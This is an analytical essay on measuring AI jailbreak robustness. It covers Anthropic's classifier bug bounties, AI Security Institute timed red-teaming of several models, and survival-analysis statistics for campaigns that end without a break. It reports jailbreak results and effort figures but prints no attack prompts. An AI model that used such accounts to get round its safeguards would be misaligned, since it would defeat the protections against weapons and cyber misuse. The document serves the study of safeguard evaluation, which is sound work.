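Anthropic opened another bounty in May 2025, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It closed on 18 May, and participants moved on to a new bounty for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announces both bounties but gives no results. The results probably appeared in January 2026 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, because two of the systems in that paper guarded those two models.

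The paper compares four designs. The "last-generation" system has separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, like the 2024 prototype. The exchange classifier replaces them with a single classifier that reads each reply together with the conversation before it. The two-stage cascade saves money by having a cheap classifier screen everything and pass about 10% of the traffic to a stronger one. The production system screens even more cheaply with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity.

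Red-teamers had to get answers to eight questions about weapons, for a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. The main measure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, which are those that pass the half-detail test on at least six questions.

| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Discovery time reported |
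|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 33 hours on average for all five |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 30 hours for the only one |

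The four universal jailbreaks in the top row don't contradict the first bounty's result of none, because the systems tested were different. The last-generation system was a new implementation of the two-classifier design, with different classifiers and a different model to guard. It was also much less restrictive. Like the other three systems in the table, it refused less than 0.1% of production traffic, compared with about 44% for the prototype. The 1,736 hours of red-teaming on the production system therefore tested something Anthropic could deploy, which makes them more relevant to real users than the larger total from 2024.

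The vulnerability rate falls from one in about 53,000 queries for the last-generation system to one in 198,000 for the production system. Discovery times follow a different pattern. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade have almost identical vulnerability rates, but one has a discovery time of 100 hours and the other 33 hours.

Part of the explanation is that the times in the table measure different things. The 27 and 100 hours are for attacks that answered all eight questions, while the 33 and 30 hours are for high-risk vulnerabilities in general. The exchange classifier's other vulnerability must have taken less than 30 hours to find, because Anthropic's researchers say the production system's 30 hours was the highest minimum discovery time of the four systems. So somebody got answers to at least six questions from the exchange classifier faster than anyone did from the production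 system, which the 100-hour figure alone doesn't show.

Anthropic's researchers prefer the rate because they expect the times to depend much more on how much red-teaming a system received. The minimum is the clearest example. Suppose a break against some system is equally likely to take any time between 10 and 110 hours to develop. If a small campaign finds one break, that break will have taken 60 hours on average. If a larger campaign finds 13 breaks in the same system, the quickest will have taken only about 17 hours on average. The minimum falls by more than two-thirds although the safeguard is the same. The production system's minimum comes from one vulnerability and the last-generation system's from 13, so the production system had an advantage on this measure regardless of its design.

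Averages also depend on the campaign. If a break takes 200 hours to develop and participants give up after 100, the average leaves it out and the system looks quicker to break than it is. Dividing the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries avoids the most obvious of these problems, because a campaign twice as large can find twice as many vulnerabilities and still have the same rate, as long as participants keep finding them at the same pace.

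But the rate is unstable when the counts are small. If one more person had found a high-risk vulnerability in the production system with the same 198,000 queries, its rate would have doubled to 0.0101, and it would have dropped from the most robust of the four systems to below both the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade. The last-generation system's last-place ranking is more certain because it had 13 vulnerabilities.

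The bounty's rules also changed halfway through. Only the campaigns on the two-stage cascade and the production system had the free access and shared grading criteria. For these, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, added 5% for each additional answer with at least three-quarters of the detail an unguarded model would give, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that got fewer questions answered.

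Some of these changes should have made breaks easier to find, and others should have lowered the rate even if the safeguards had stayed the same. For example, smaller payments for partial success give a participant whose attack works on six questions more reason to hold it back while she tries for all eight. If she never gets further, the attack may not appear in the figures, even though it would have counted as a high-risk vulnerability had she submitted it. The comparison between the first two systems is cleaner, because Anthropic used the same protocol for both.

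Even those two guarded different models. Anthropic's researchers doubt that this made much difference, because they think the classifiers account for most of a system's robustness. The results of replaying prompts from the first bounty support this view, since refusal training alone lowered the success rate from about 16% to 14%, while the classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. That evidence comes from an older model, though, and newer models may be better at refusing.

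### What outside experts found

*Constitutional Classifiers++* states in its main text that no single jailbreak of the two-stage cascade got answers to all eight questions with detail similar to an unguarded model's. A footnote adds that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the system, using substantial effort and automated tools.

The footnote doesn't give the experts' names, the number of jailbreaks or the hours they took. In their acknowledgements, the researchers thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions of the system, but don't say what each one found.

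The brief footnote is probably the paper's best evidence on how to interpret a bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak. Participants in this one sent 569,000 queries and found five high-risk vulnerabilities, so they were active and competent. Yet people with other skills and tools found universal jailbreaks. The bounty's result accurately described what its participants had achieved, but it would have been wrong to infer that the system had no universal jailbreak.

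The main text also uses a stricter standard for jailbreaks of the two-stage cascade than for jailbreaks of the other systems. For the last-generation system, the paper counts jailbreaks that answered all eight questions with half the unguarded model's detail. For the cascade, it rules out only jailbreaks with a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, so one of the five vulnerabilities may have met the half-detail standard on all eight questions.

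The paper on the production system has no such footnote, and its claim is stronger because it rules out a universal jailbreak even at half detail. But participants sent this system only about a third as many queries as they had sent the two-stage cascade, and the paper doesn't report that outside experts tried and failed to break it. Since experts broke the cascade, they might also break this system, perhaps with more effort. Anthropic's summary for a general audience reports that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak in the new system, but doesn't mention that experts broke the earlier one.

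### Bounties since January 2026

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a continuing bounty that pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak of the classifiers on the company's most advanced model. The questions now concern biological threats. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to reveal the questions, details of the safeguards, or any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed.

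There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but the agreement means that outsiders will normally hear about one only if Anthropic decides to tell them. A long period without news from the bounty therefore doesn't mean that nobody found a jailbreak in that time.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that participants in an external bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the model hands certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

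Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic disputed this in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, arguing that a true jailbreak has to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The company said that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers, that some of the published answers didn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

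Fable 5 lasted a few days at most if a break means getting the model to continue after a refusal. If only dangerous help counts, Pliny's examples don't show a break, provided that Anthropic assessed them correctly. The bounty's 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are compatible with both definitions, because a universal jailbreak is much harder to achieve.

Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit, a working means of attack. Their report prompted the US government to place export controls on the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The order came on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic accepted that the researchers had obtained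 these answers but said that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its newest models.

Under that defence, whether a result counts as a break depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic's draft severity scale applies the same reasoning to Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw then, when nothing else could find it, would have rated high, but one that did so today would rate zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw. This is a reasonable way to rate the danger, but it means a result can count as a break one year and not the next, with no change in the safeguard or in the effort needed to get past it.

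Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The version of Fable 5 that returned on 1 July was therefore more restrictive than the one released in June, so we can't assume that the 1,000 hours of testing before the first release applies to it.

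## Timed attacks by expert teams

Effort figures also come from tests in which a small expert team attacks one system, normally until it succeeds, and reports how long that took. The team knows its own hours, so nobody has to reconstruct them from query logs. These tests also usually produce a time to first jailbreak, which is unavailable when a bounty ends without a successful attack.

The AI Security Institute has published several measurements of the time to a first successful jailbreak. It tests systems in partnership with their developers, who fix the vulnerabilities it reports. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system in its trends report.

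### Ten minutes and seven hours

In that December 2025 report, the institute compares two leading systems released six months apart. Its red-teamers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and over seven hours for the second, which the institute describes as about 40 times as long.

Timing ended when an expert had an attack that made the model comply with a high share of harmful biological requests, of a kind its developer had trained it to refuse. The institute describes the times as those of "an expert red-teamer", in the singular, so they are presumably hours of labour rather than elapsed time. In its account of the comparison, the institute doesn't name the models, give the number of requests or describe the red-teamers' access. It cautions that compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because the measure doesn't capture whether the answers were accurate or whether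 a novice could have used them.

The team broke the first model with a public attack that, as Davies puts it, "we already knew about", but had to develop a new attack for the second. The 10 minutes for the first model therefore exclude the time the public attack's inventor spent developing it. If that took a hypothetical five hours, breaking the first model from scratch would have taken 5 hours and 10 minutes, and the second model would have taken only about 1.4 times as long. The real development time could be much shorter or longer.

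Leaving out the inventor's time is reasonable if we want to know how quickly somebody could get harmful help from a model on a given day, since real attackers can use public attacks too. But a time measured this way can change suddenly. A developer that blocks every public attack may raise it from minutes to hours, even if the system is no better at resisting attacks nobody has thought of yet. It can also fall sharply once a new attack is published. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the second one, but a novice who found a copy online might need only about as long as the experts needed with the first model, unless the developer had fixed the weakness by then.

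### Times by category, developer and access

The institute also found wide differences between systems of about the same age, and within single systems. The times below, by category and by developer, are round figures from Davies's talk.

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 42 |
| Category of request, same model | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse | About 30 |
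| Developer, recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

Times differ nearly as much between categories of request in one model as between the two generations. If the institute had timed its second model on something other than biology, it might have reported no progress. An average would also mislead, because a model that takes five hours to break for biological requests and ten minutes for everything else averages 2 hours and 35 minutes, which is far from both. Readers need a separate time for each category, and a developer that publishes only one time has probably chosen the category it defends best.

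The institute gives two possible explanations for the gap between categories. Developers may build a safeguard, such as a separate monitoring model, for one category but not the others. Some categories also have fewer legitimate uses, so developers can block requests more aggressively without annoying ordinary customers. Protection can be uneven even within a category. The institute found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, which makes the time to first break effectively zero for those requests.

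Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are as quick to break as the poorly defended closed ones because users can cheaply remove the safeguards. A developer can patch a closed model after a break and force attackers to start again, but can't patch the copies of an open-weight model that people already have. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own data. This intermediate kind of access can also create weaknesses, so a time measured through the ordinary chat window may not hold for those customers.

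The institute found little relationship between capability and robustness in data from a public attack competition, although more capable models might be expected to be better at recognising what an attacker is after. Models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies sees a slight upward trend in the same data but attributes the 40-fold change to companies' investment in safeguards. The competition measured success rates rather than times, so this is indirect evidence. If Davies is right, a model's successor could take less time to break if the developer spent less on defending it.

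### Six hours against GPT-5.5

The six hours that The Star reported for OpenAI's newest chatbot appear to come from the institute's test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI describes in the model's system card, a document reporting how a developer tested its model. The institute found a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model acted as an agent, using tools over several steps. The jailbreak took "six hours of expert red-teaming to develop".

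This is a much stronger result than the "hacking tips" in the newspaper. It also suggests that the six hours are hours of labour, but the wording leaves some doubt. The Star describes four of the institute's experts attacking an unnamed chatbot together, helped by a program that sent it thousands of prompts. If four people had spent six hours on GPT-5.5 in the same way, that would be 24 hours of labour, not counting the time they spent writing the program.

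After the test, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. The institute couldn't check the final configuration because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. The Decoder also reported that the fix remained unverified. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI later changed, and nobody has published a time for the updated ones.

OpenAI also had outside experts attack the model's cyber and biological safeguards. It reports that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from these campaigns, but it doesn't say how many hours the campaigns took. As with the replayed bounty prompts, blocking known jailbreaks doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a new one.

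The six hours may still be a sign of progress outside biology. Finding a jailbreak for hacking requests took six hours here, compared with about ten minutes for harmful requests outside biology on one model in Davies's talk. But that model may have come from another company, and Davies doesn't say whether the requests included hacking.

### Claude Fable 5 before and after release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is unusual in predicting how long the model's safeguards will hold. Anthropic doesn't expect the cyber classifiers to be perfect, but it expects them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The card reports several tests, most of them on a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

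| Attackers | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours | A jailbreak for single questions about hacking |
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | About two more days | A jailbreak that sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly the Opus 4.8 variant | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A working attack on a flaw in the Firefox browser |
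| Trajectory Labs | Mostly the Opus 4.8 variant | About five days on another technique | No universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly the Opus 4.8 variant | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 variant | About 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |

Whether Anthropic's prediction held depends on what counts as a break. The institute got answers to single questions within hours. When Anthropic released the model, the institute had not got it to complete long tasks reliably and was still modifying its attack. Its result for long tasks is therefore right-censored, which is rare for its tests. Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop long tasks because it thinks widespread abuse depends on them.

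The difference between these two days and the six hours for GPT-5.5 doesn't show that Fable 5 is several times harder to break. The institute warns that the time and effort involved don't measure how robust Fable 5's safeguards are relative to others. It had a compressed period for testing and had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so it spent part of the two days on its own tools.

Trajectory Labs' five days cover only the work of adapting an existing attack to the launch version of the safeguards. Its testers had developed the attack against an earlier version, so the full development time was longer. However, a real attacker who had followed the product through several versions would have had the same head start.

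The 1,000 hours that the press reported at launch probably came from the public bounty. Anthropic derives the figure from about 100,000 attempts, or 100 an hour, and calls it an order-of-magnitude estimate. Only the private bounty tested Fable 5 itself. If its 2,000 submissions came at the same pace, they took about 20 hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers on the two models weren't identical. It also notes that participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or go back a step after a block, both of which a real attacker might do.

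Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that its restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed the public jailbreak claim. Whatever the merits of the published examples, the institute's result makes it plausible that a skilled member of the public could have got answers to single questions that quickly. It gives much less support to the claim that anyone had a universal jailbreak. "Within days" is also calendar time, so it can't be compared with the hours an expert team worked.

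### Other measures in later releases

OpenAI's headline figure for GPT-5.6 measures computing time. OpenAI dedicated over 700,000 "A100e GPU hours", meaning hours on a processor equivalent to Nvidia's A100 chip, to an automated search for universal jailbreaks. A thousand such chips would take about 29 days to do that much work. The search found universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI used to improve the safeguards. The figure shows how much computing went into the whole search, not how long the first jailbreak took or how long the model went without one. OpenAI could double it by renting more chips, with no change in the safeguards.

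OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of nearly five. An expert wouldn't necessarily need five times as long to jailbreak Astra, because an expert isn't limited to the attacks in the set. In Astra's system card, OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than Sol, citing automated red-teaming, repeat tests of jailbreaks from earlier periods, and work by internal and external testers. The card gives no figure in hours for that claim.

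Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, summarises the result by severity, reporting that Anthropic has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the highest of the five levels on Anthropic's draft scale, so the statement doesn't rule out a jailbreak rated high, the next level down. These figures can't be used to continue the institute's comparison into late 2026, because none of them measures how long an expert needed.

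### How much weight the 40-fold ratio can bear

Unlike most comparisons, the institute's avoids many of the differences that make bounties hard to compare, because one organisation tested both models on the same category of request and its two attacks performed about equally well. It doesn't hold the attackers constant, though, because a standing team learns. Davies says that his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress, and he expects this to continue. If the team became twice as fast in the six months between the models, the earlier team would have needed 14 hours for the second jailbreak instead of seven, and the ratio would have been 84. In this respect the published ratio understates the improvement.

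The developers also learn from the team. The institute tells them about its attacks, and they fix the weaknesses and can test later models against the same attacks. A new model may therefore be especially well prepared for the institute's methods, and another team with ideas it has never shared might break the model sooner. In this respect the ratio overstates the improvement. The published times can't show which effect is larger. A second team without access to the institute's attacks could give some idea by timing itself on both models.

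Luck also plays a part, since an expert may happen to try the right idea first or last. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that the hazard is constant, so that discovery times follow an exponential distribution. If two models are equally hard to break, the chance that the second takes at least *r* times as long as the first is

1 / (1 + *r*).

For *r* = 42 this is 1/43, or about 2.3%, so luck alone would rarely produce such a gap. But the size of the gap remains very uncertain. Under the same assumption, the observed ratio falls within a factor of 39 of the true one 95% of the time, so the true ratio of average times could be anything from about 1.1 to 1,600. Real discovery times may vary less than this assumption implies, which would narrow the range, and applying a known attack probably involves little luck. Even so, one time for each model isn't enough to distinguish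 a 40-fold improvement from a 10-fold one.

The 2.3% figure also holds only if the institute didn't choose the pair because the gap was large. The institute presents the two models as an example of progress. Its report draws on research on more than 30 systems, though the institute may not have timed attacks on all of them. If a team timed one attack on each of ten equally robust systems, the longest time would be at least 42 times the shortest in about 48% of cases, again assuming exponentially distributed times.

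The better evidence for a real improvement is that the second model required a new attack, while a public jailbreak was enough for the first. By the time of the second model, several companies had added real-time monitoring and new safety training, and were working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Those changes would explain why the institute's experts needed a working day to do what had previously taken them ten minutes.

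## How to treat a campaign that ends without a break

Sometimes testers stop before anyone succeeds, so the campaign gives the hours spent but no time to first break. The same happens with a single participant who gives up while others carry on.

Medical researchers often meet this problem, because a study of how long patients live usually closes while some are still alive. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, explains that the recorded time for such a patient understates the true one. This is called right-censoring, and it would have happened in the invented campaign if the campaign had closed on the evening before Ana's break.

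### What happens to the average

Suppose 1,000 red-teamers each attack a copy of the same system and would need 100 hours on average to find a break. Suppose the hazard is constant, so that someone who has worked for 40 hours is as likely to succeed in the next hour as someone who has just started. Each person stops after finding a break or after 50 hours, whichever comes first. On average, 393 will find a break and 607 will stop without one.

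An analyst who drops the 607 and averages the discovery times of the 393 gets about 23 hours, less than a quarter of the true figure. This average cannot exceed 50 hours, however strong the safeguard, because nobody worked longer than that. *DeepSurv*, a paper on predicting patients' survival, warns that standard regression methods typically discard censored records as missing data, which can bias the results.

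Dropping the no-break outcomes also hides differences between systems. If the true average were 1,000 hours instead of 100, about 49 people would succeed within 50 hours. Their average discovery time would be about 25 hours, only two hours longer than for the first system, although the second is ten times as hard to break. Systems with similar discovery times in *Constitutional Classifiers++* could therefore differ widely in strength.

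Recording the 607 as breaks at the moment they stopped raises the average to about 39 hours. That is closer but still far too low, because it counts 607 people as having succeeded when they hadn't. Recording their times as infinite makes the average too high, since even one infinite value makes it infinite. It also treats people who would have succeeded in hour 51 as if they never would.

The right answer can be calculated from the log. The 1,000 red-teamers worked a total of about 39,300 hours and found 393 breaks, or about one per 100 hours.

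### Breaks divided by exposure

That calculation works because the hazard in the example is constant. Call it *λ*. The chance of getting through a very short stretch of effort Δ without a break is 1 − *λ*Δ. Multiplying the chances for all the short stretches that make up *T* hours gives the survival function

*R*(*T*) = e^(−*λT*),

and the mean effort to a break is 1/*λ*. If red-teamers find *k* breaks in a total exposure of *T* hours, the value of *λ* that makes this result most likely is

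*λ* = *k*/*T*.

Campaigns that end without a break add to *T* but not to *k*, so they lower the estimated rate, and no one has to guess when the attackers would have succeeded.

Engineers use the same method for equipment. According to a chapter on reliability testing from the US National Academies, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean *λ* times the total time on test when the hazard is constant. This distribution gives the probability of each possible number of events when events occur independently at a steady rate. Only the total time matters, so 100 people working 10 hours each count the same as 10 people working 100 hours each. Real attackers may not be interchangeable in this way, but assuming they are makes it possible to see how much a campaign can establish even in this simple case.

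### No break in *T* hours

With no breaks, *k*/*T* is zero and the estimated mean is infinite, which isn't credible. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors. None of the first 100 patients has a cardiac arrest. The risk is evidently low, but having no arrests among 100 patients doesn't prove that it is zero.

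We can still ask which rates would make the result surprising. If the rate is *λ*, the chance of seeing no break in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). Setting that chance to 5% gives

*λ* = −ln(0.05)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*.

At any rate above about 3/*T*, at least one break would have turned up more than 95% of the time. This is the 95% upper limit on the rate, and its inverse, about *T*/3, is the 95% lower limit on the mean. Doctors call the approximation the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urge surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero. Their version is 3/*n* for *n* patients and is meant for groups of more than 30. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which also works for small groups.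 For ten patients it is 26%, compared with 30% by the rule of three.

Anthropic's first classifier bounty had no accepted universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours. Dividing by −ln(0.05), or 2.996, gives a mean time to the first jailbreak of at least about 1,580 hours. Sharma and colleagues report an interval of 3,242 to 7,417 for the estimated hours, which puts that minimum between about 1,080 and 2,480 hours.

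A result of "over 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" supports the claim that the mean time to a universal jailbreak is at least about 1,000 hours. A system with a true mean of 1,000 hours would survive 3,000 hours of attack about 5% of the time, so we can't quite rule out a mean that low at the usual 95% confidence level. The true mean could also be 100,000 hours, because the calculation gives only a lower bound.

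The first break can still come before the floor, because with a constant hazard it often comes long before the mean. If the mean were 1,580 hours, one campaign in ten would have its first break within about 170 hours.

Carter and Woolson also use the formula to plan studies. They calculate that seven patients without hearing loss would be enough to conclude, at 90% confidence, that a treatment causes hearing loss in fewer than 31% of patients. A developer could likewise plan a campaign by choosing the mean it wants to claim and running the campaign for three times that many hours. But a system whose true mean is only just above the claimed one will usually fail the test. A system needs a true mean of about 13,400 hours to have an 80% chance of lasting 3,000 hours without a break, and so of supporting a claim of 1,000 hours.

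### What the limit depends on

The limit depends on the confidence level as well as the hours. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations*, part of a manual for reliability software, notes that engineers often use the 50% limit as a best estimate. For the bounty, that would be about 6,800 hours instead of 1,580. PTC advises caution because, at this value, a campaign would have only a 50% chance of ending without a break. At 5% confidence, the "lower bound" rises to about 92,000 hours. All three figures come from the same campaign, so a developer who reports one needs to include its confidence level.

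Ranking systems by their limits would also be a mistake. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* had no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, which supports a mean time to jailbreak of at least about 580 hours. The public bounty on a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 had none in roughly 1,000 hours, which supports at least about 330. Both limits are lower than the first bounty's 1,580 hours because people spent less time attacking these systems, and they would still be lower if both systems were far stronger.

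A system with no observed universal jailbreak can look worse than one with several if a reader mistakes the upper limit on its rate for an estimate. The production system had none in 198,000 queries, so the upper limit on its rate is one in about 66,000. The last-generation system had four in 695,000, or one in about 174,000. Comparing these two figures directly would make the production system seem more than twice as easy to break. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to judging the safety of drugs, describes the same paradox, in which the rule of three can make a side effect nobody has observed seem more common than it is.

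Counting people instead of hours gives a useful check. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends the binomial distribution when the denominator is a number of patients and the Poisson when it is a number of patient-years. The first bounty had 183 active participants, and none had an accepted universal jailbreak, so the exact binomial upper limit on the success rate is about 1.6%. If 1,000 similar people each attacked the system for about as long, up to 16 successes would be compatible with the bounty's result. This method doesn't require a constant hazard, but it does assume that future attackers resemble the participants and put in similar effort.

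All of these calculations assume that the organisers would have recognised a break. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

Clark and colleagues explain that the definition of the event also matters. In a study of deaths from ovarian cancer, a patient who dies of something else is censored at that point, but in a study of overall survival the same death is an event. They prefer outcomes that researchers can't misclassify, and regard death from any cause as more robust than death from a particular one. The report that Anthropic excluded from its first bounty can likewise count as an event or as censoring.

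With one break in *T* hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 4.74/*T*, the rate at which one break or none would occur 5% of the time. Counting the excluded report therefore reduces the 95% lower limit on the mean time to a break from about 1,580 hours to about 1,000.

### One break in 3,700 hours

A single break gives us an estimate as well as a limit, but the estimate is imprecise. Anthropic's post on its public demo reports one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, so that is the estimated mean. To find the range of plausible means, we rule out the rates at which one break would be surprisingly few or many.

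A campaign expected to produce 5.57 breaks would produce one or none only 2.5% of the time, and a campaign expected to produce 0.0253 would produce one or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing 3,700 hours by these numbers gives a 95% interval of about 660 to 146,000 hours per break. At 2,000 hours a year, one full-time attacker might need anywhere from a few months to about 70 years, on average, to find a universal jailbreak.

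This interval also depends on what counts as a break. Including the borderline jailbreak gives two breaks in 3,700 hours and an interval of about 510 to 15,300 hours. Counting all four participants who passed the eight questions narrows it to about 360 to 3,400 hours. The looser criterion gives a more precise estimate because more people met it, but it estimates the time to a different outcome.

The reason a campaign stopped also matters. PTC's *Confidence Intervals* separates tests that end at a set time from tests that end at a set number of failures. The demo ended at a set time. If Anthropic had instead closed it at the first universal jailbreak, after 3,700 hours, we would know that the system had survived nearly all of those hours without a break, and the lower end of the interval would be about 1,000 hours instead of 660.

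### Survival curves for individual red-teamers

If the organisers know how long each person worked, they don't have to assume a constant hazard. The Kaplan-Meier estimator builds the survival function directly from the individual times. It moves forward from one break to the next and calculates what share of the people still working got past each one without success. If *n* people are still working just before time *t*, and *d* of them find a break at *t*, then

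*R*(just after *t*) = *R*(just before *t*) × (1 − *d*/*n*).

Here *R* is the probability that a single red-teamer has not yet found a break. In a hypothetical campaign, five people attack the same system separately. Carla, Elena and Farid find breaks, while Dev and Grace stop early without finding one.

| Hours worked | What happens | Still working just before | Share without a break at this point | Estimated survival afterwards |
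|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Carla finds a break | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 20 | Dev stops | 4 | No change | 80% |
| 30 | Elena finds a break | 3 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 40 | Farid finds a break | 2 | 1/2 | 27% |
| 60 | Grace stops | 1 | No change | 27% |

The calculation includes Dev for the 20 hours he worked. At hour 10, he is one of the five people who could have found a break and one of the four who didn't. After hour 20 he leaves the calculation, and each later break affects the result more because fewer people remain.

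The estimated survival at hour 40 is 27%. Dropping Dev and Grace would have made it zero, since the other three had all succeeded by then. Counting both as permanent failures would have made it 40%. The constant-hazard method uses three breaks in 160 hours, a mean of 53 hours per break, and gives 47% survival at hour 40. With only five people, the gap between 27% and 47% is no reason to reject a constant hazard. The end of the curve is especially uncertain because it depends on Grace alone, and Clark and colleagues suggest cutting such curves off before the last few people leave.

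### Why people stop

The Kaplan-Meier method works only if the people who stop are as likely to succeed later as those who continue. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who leave a trial because the drug is making them ill or their condition is getting worse. Because their departure is a sign of what would have happened next, the standard methods are invalid in such cases.

The table's 27% survival estimate for hour 40 assumes that Dev stopped at hour 20 for a reason unrelated to his chances of success, such as the end of his holiday. If he stopped because he had run out of ideas and would never have found a break, the estimate should be 40%. Many people who give up on a bounty are probably in this position. Those who continue have better chances, so a curve that treats them as typical makes the system look easier to break than it is for the whole group.

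The error can also make the survival estimate too high. Dev may have stopped because he had an attack that almost worked and wanted to save it for a campaign with a larger prize. If he would have succeeded within minutes had he continued, survival at hour 40 should be 20%. The AI Security Institute was still improving a partly successful attack on Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic released the model. Treating that test as if it had stopped for reasons unrelated to the attack's progress would probably make the safeguards look stronger than they were.

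A campaign that ends at its first break stops timing everyone when one person succeeds. If the invented campaign had ended when Carla found her break, the curve would have one step, from 100% to 80% at hour 10, and end there. That step is still valid if the five worked separately, because Carla's success doesn't suggest that anyone else was close. But red-teamers often share ideas. If Dev and Elena had been working from Carla's notes, they might have been only an hour behind her, and the method would wrongly treat them as average people who happened to stop at hour 10.

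### Thirteen breaks against one

With a full set of individual times, the organisers could compare two systems properly. Clark and colleagues demonstrate one method, the logrank test, on a trial of 164 lung cancer patients, some of whom received chemotherapy as well as radiotherapy. The test goes through the relapses in order and calculates how many each group would be expected to have if the treatments were equally good. The chemotherapy group had 54 relapses against an expected 70.6, and the other group had 70 against 53.4. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

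Anthropic publishes totals for its campaigns, not a list of each participant's hours and result, so outsiders have to compare counts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries for the last-generation system and one in 198,000 for the production system. The second rate is 73% lower. To see whether luck could explain that, suppose the true rates are equal. The production system received 198,000 of the 893,000 queries, so each of the 14 vulnerabilities had a 22.2% chance of turning up there. The chance that at most one did is

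0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15.

Two equally robust systems would therefore produce a split at least this favourable to the newer one about 15% of the time. Researchers usually require 5% or less, so the counts alone don't establish that the production system is harder to break.

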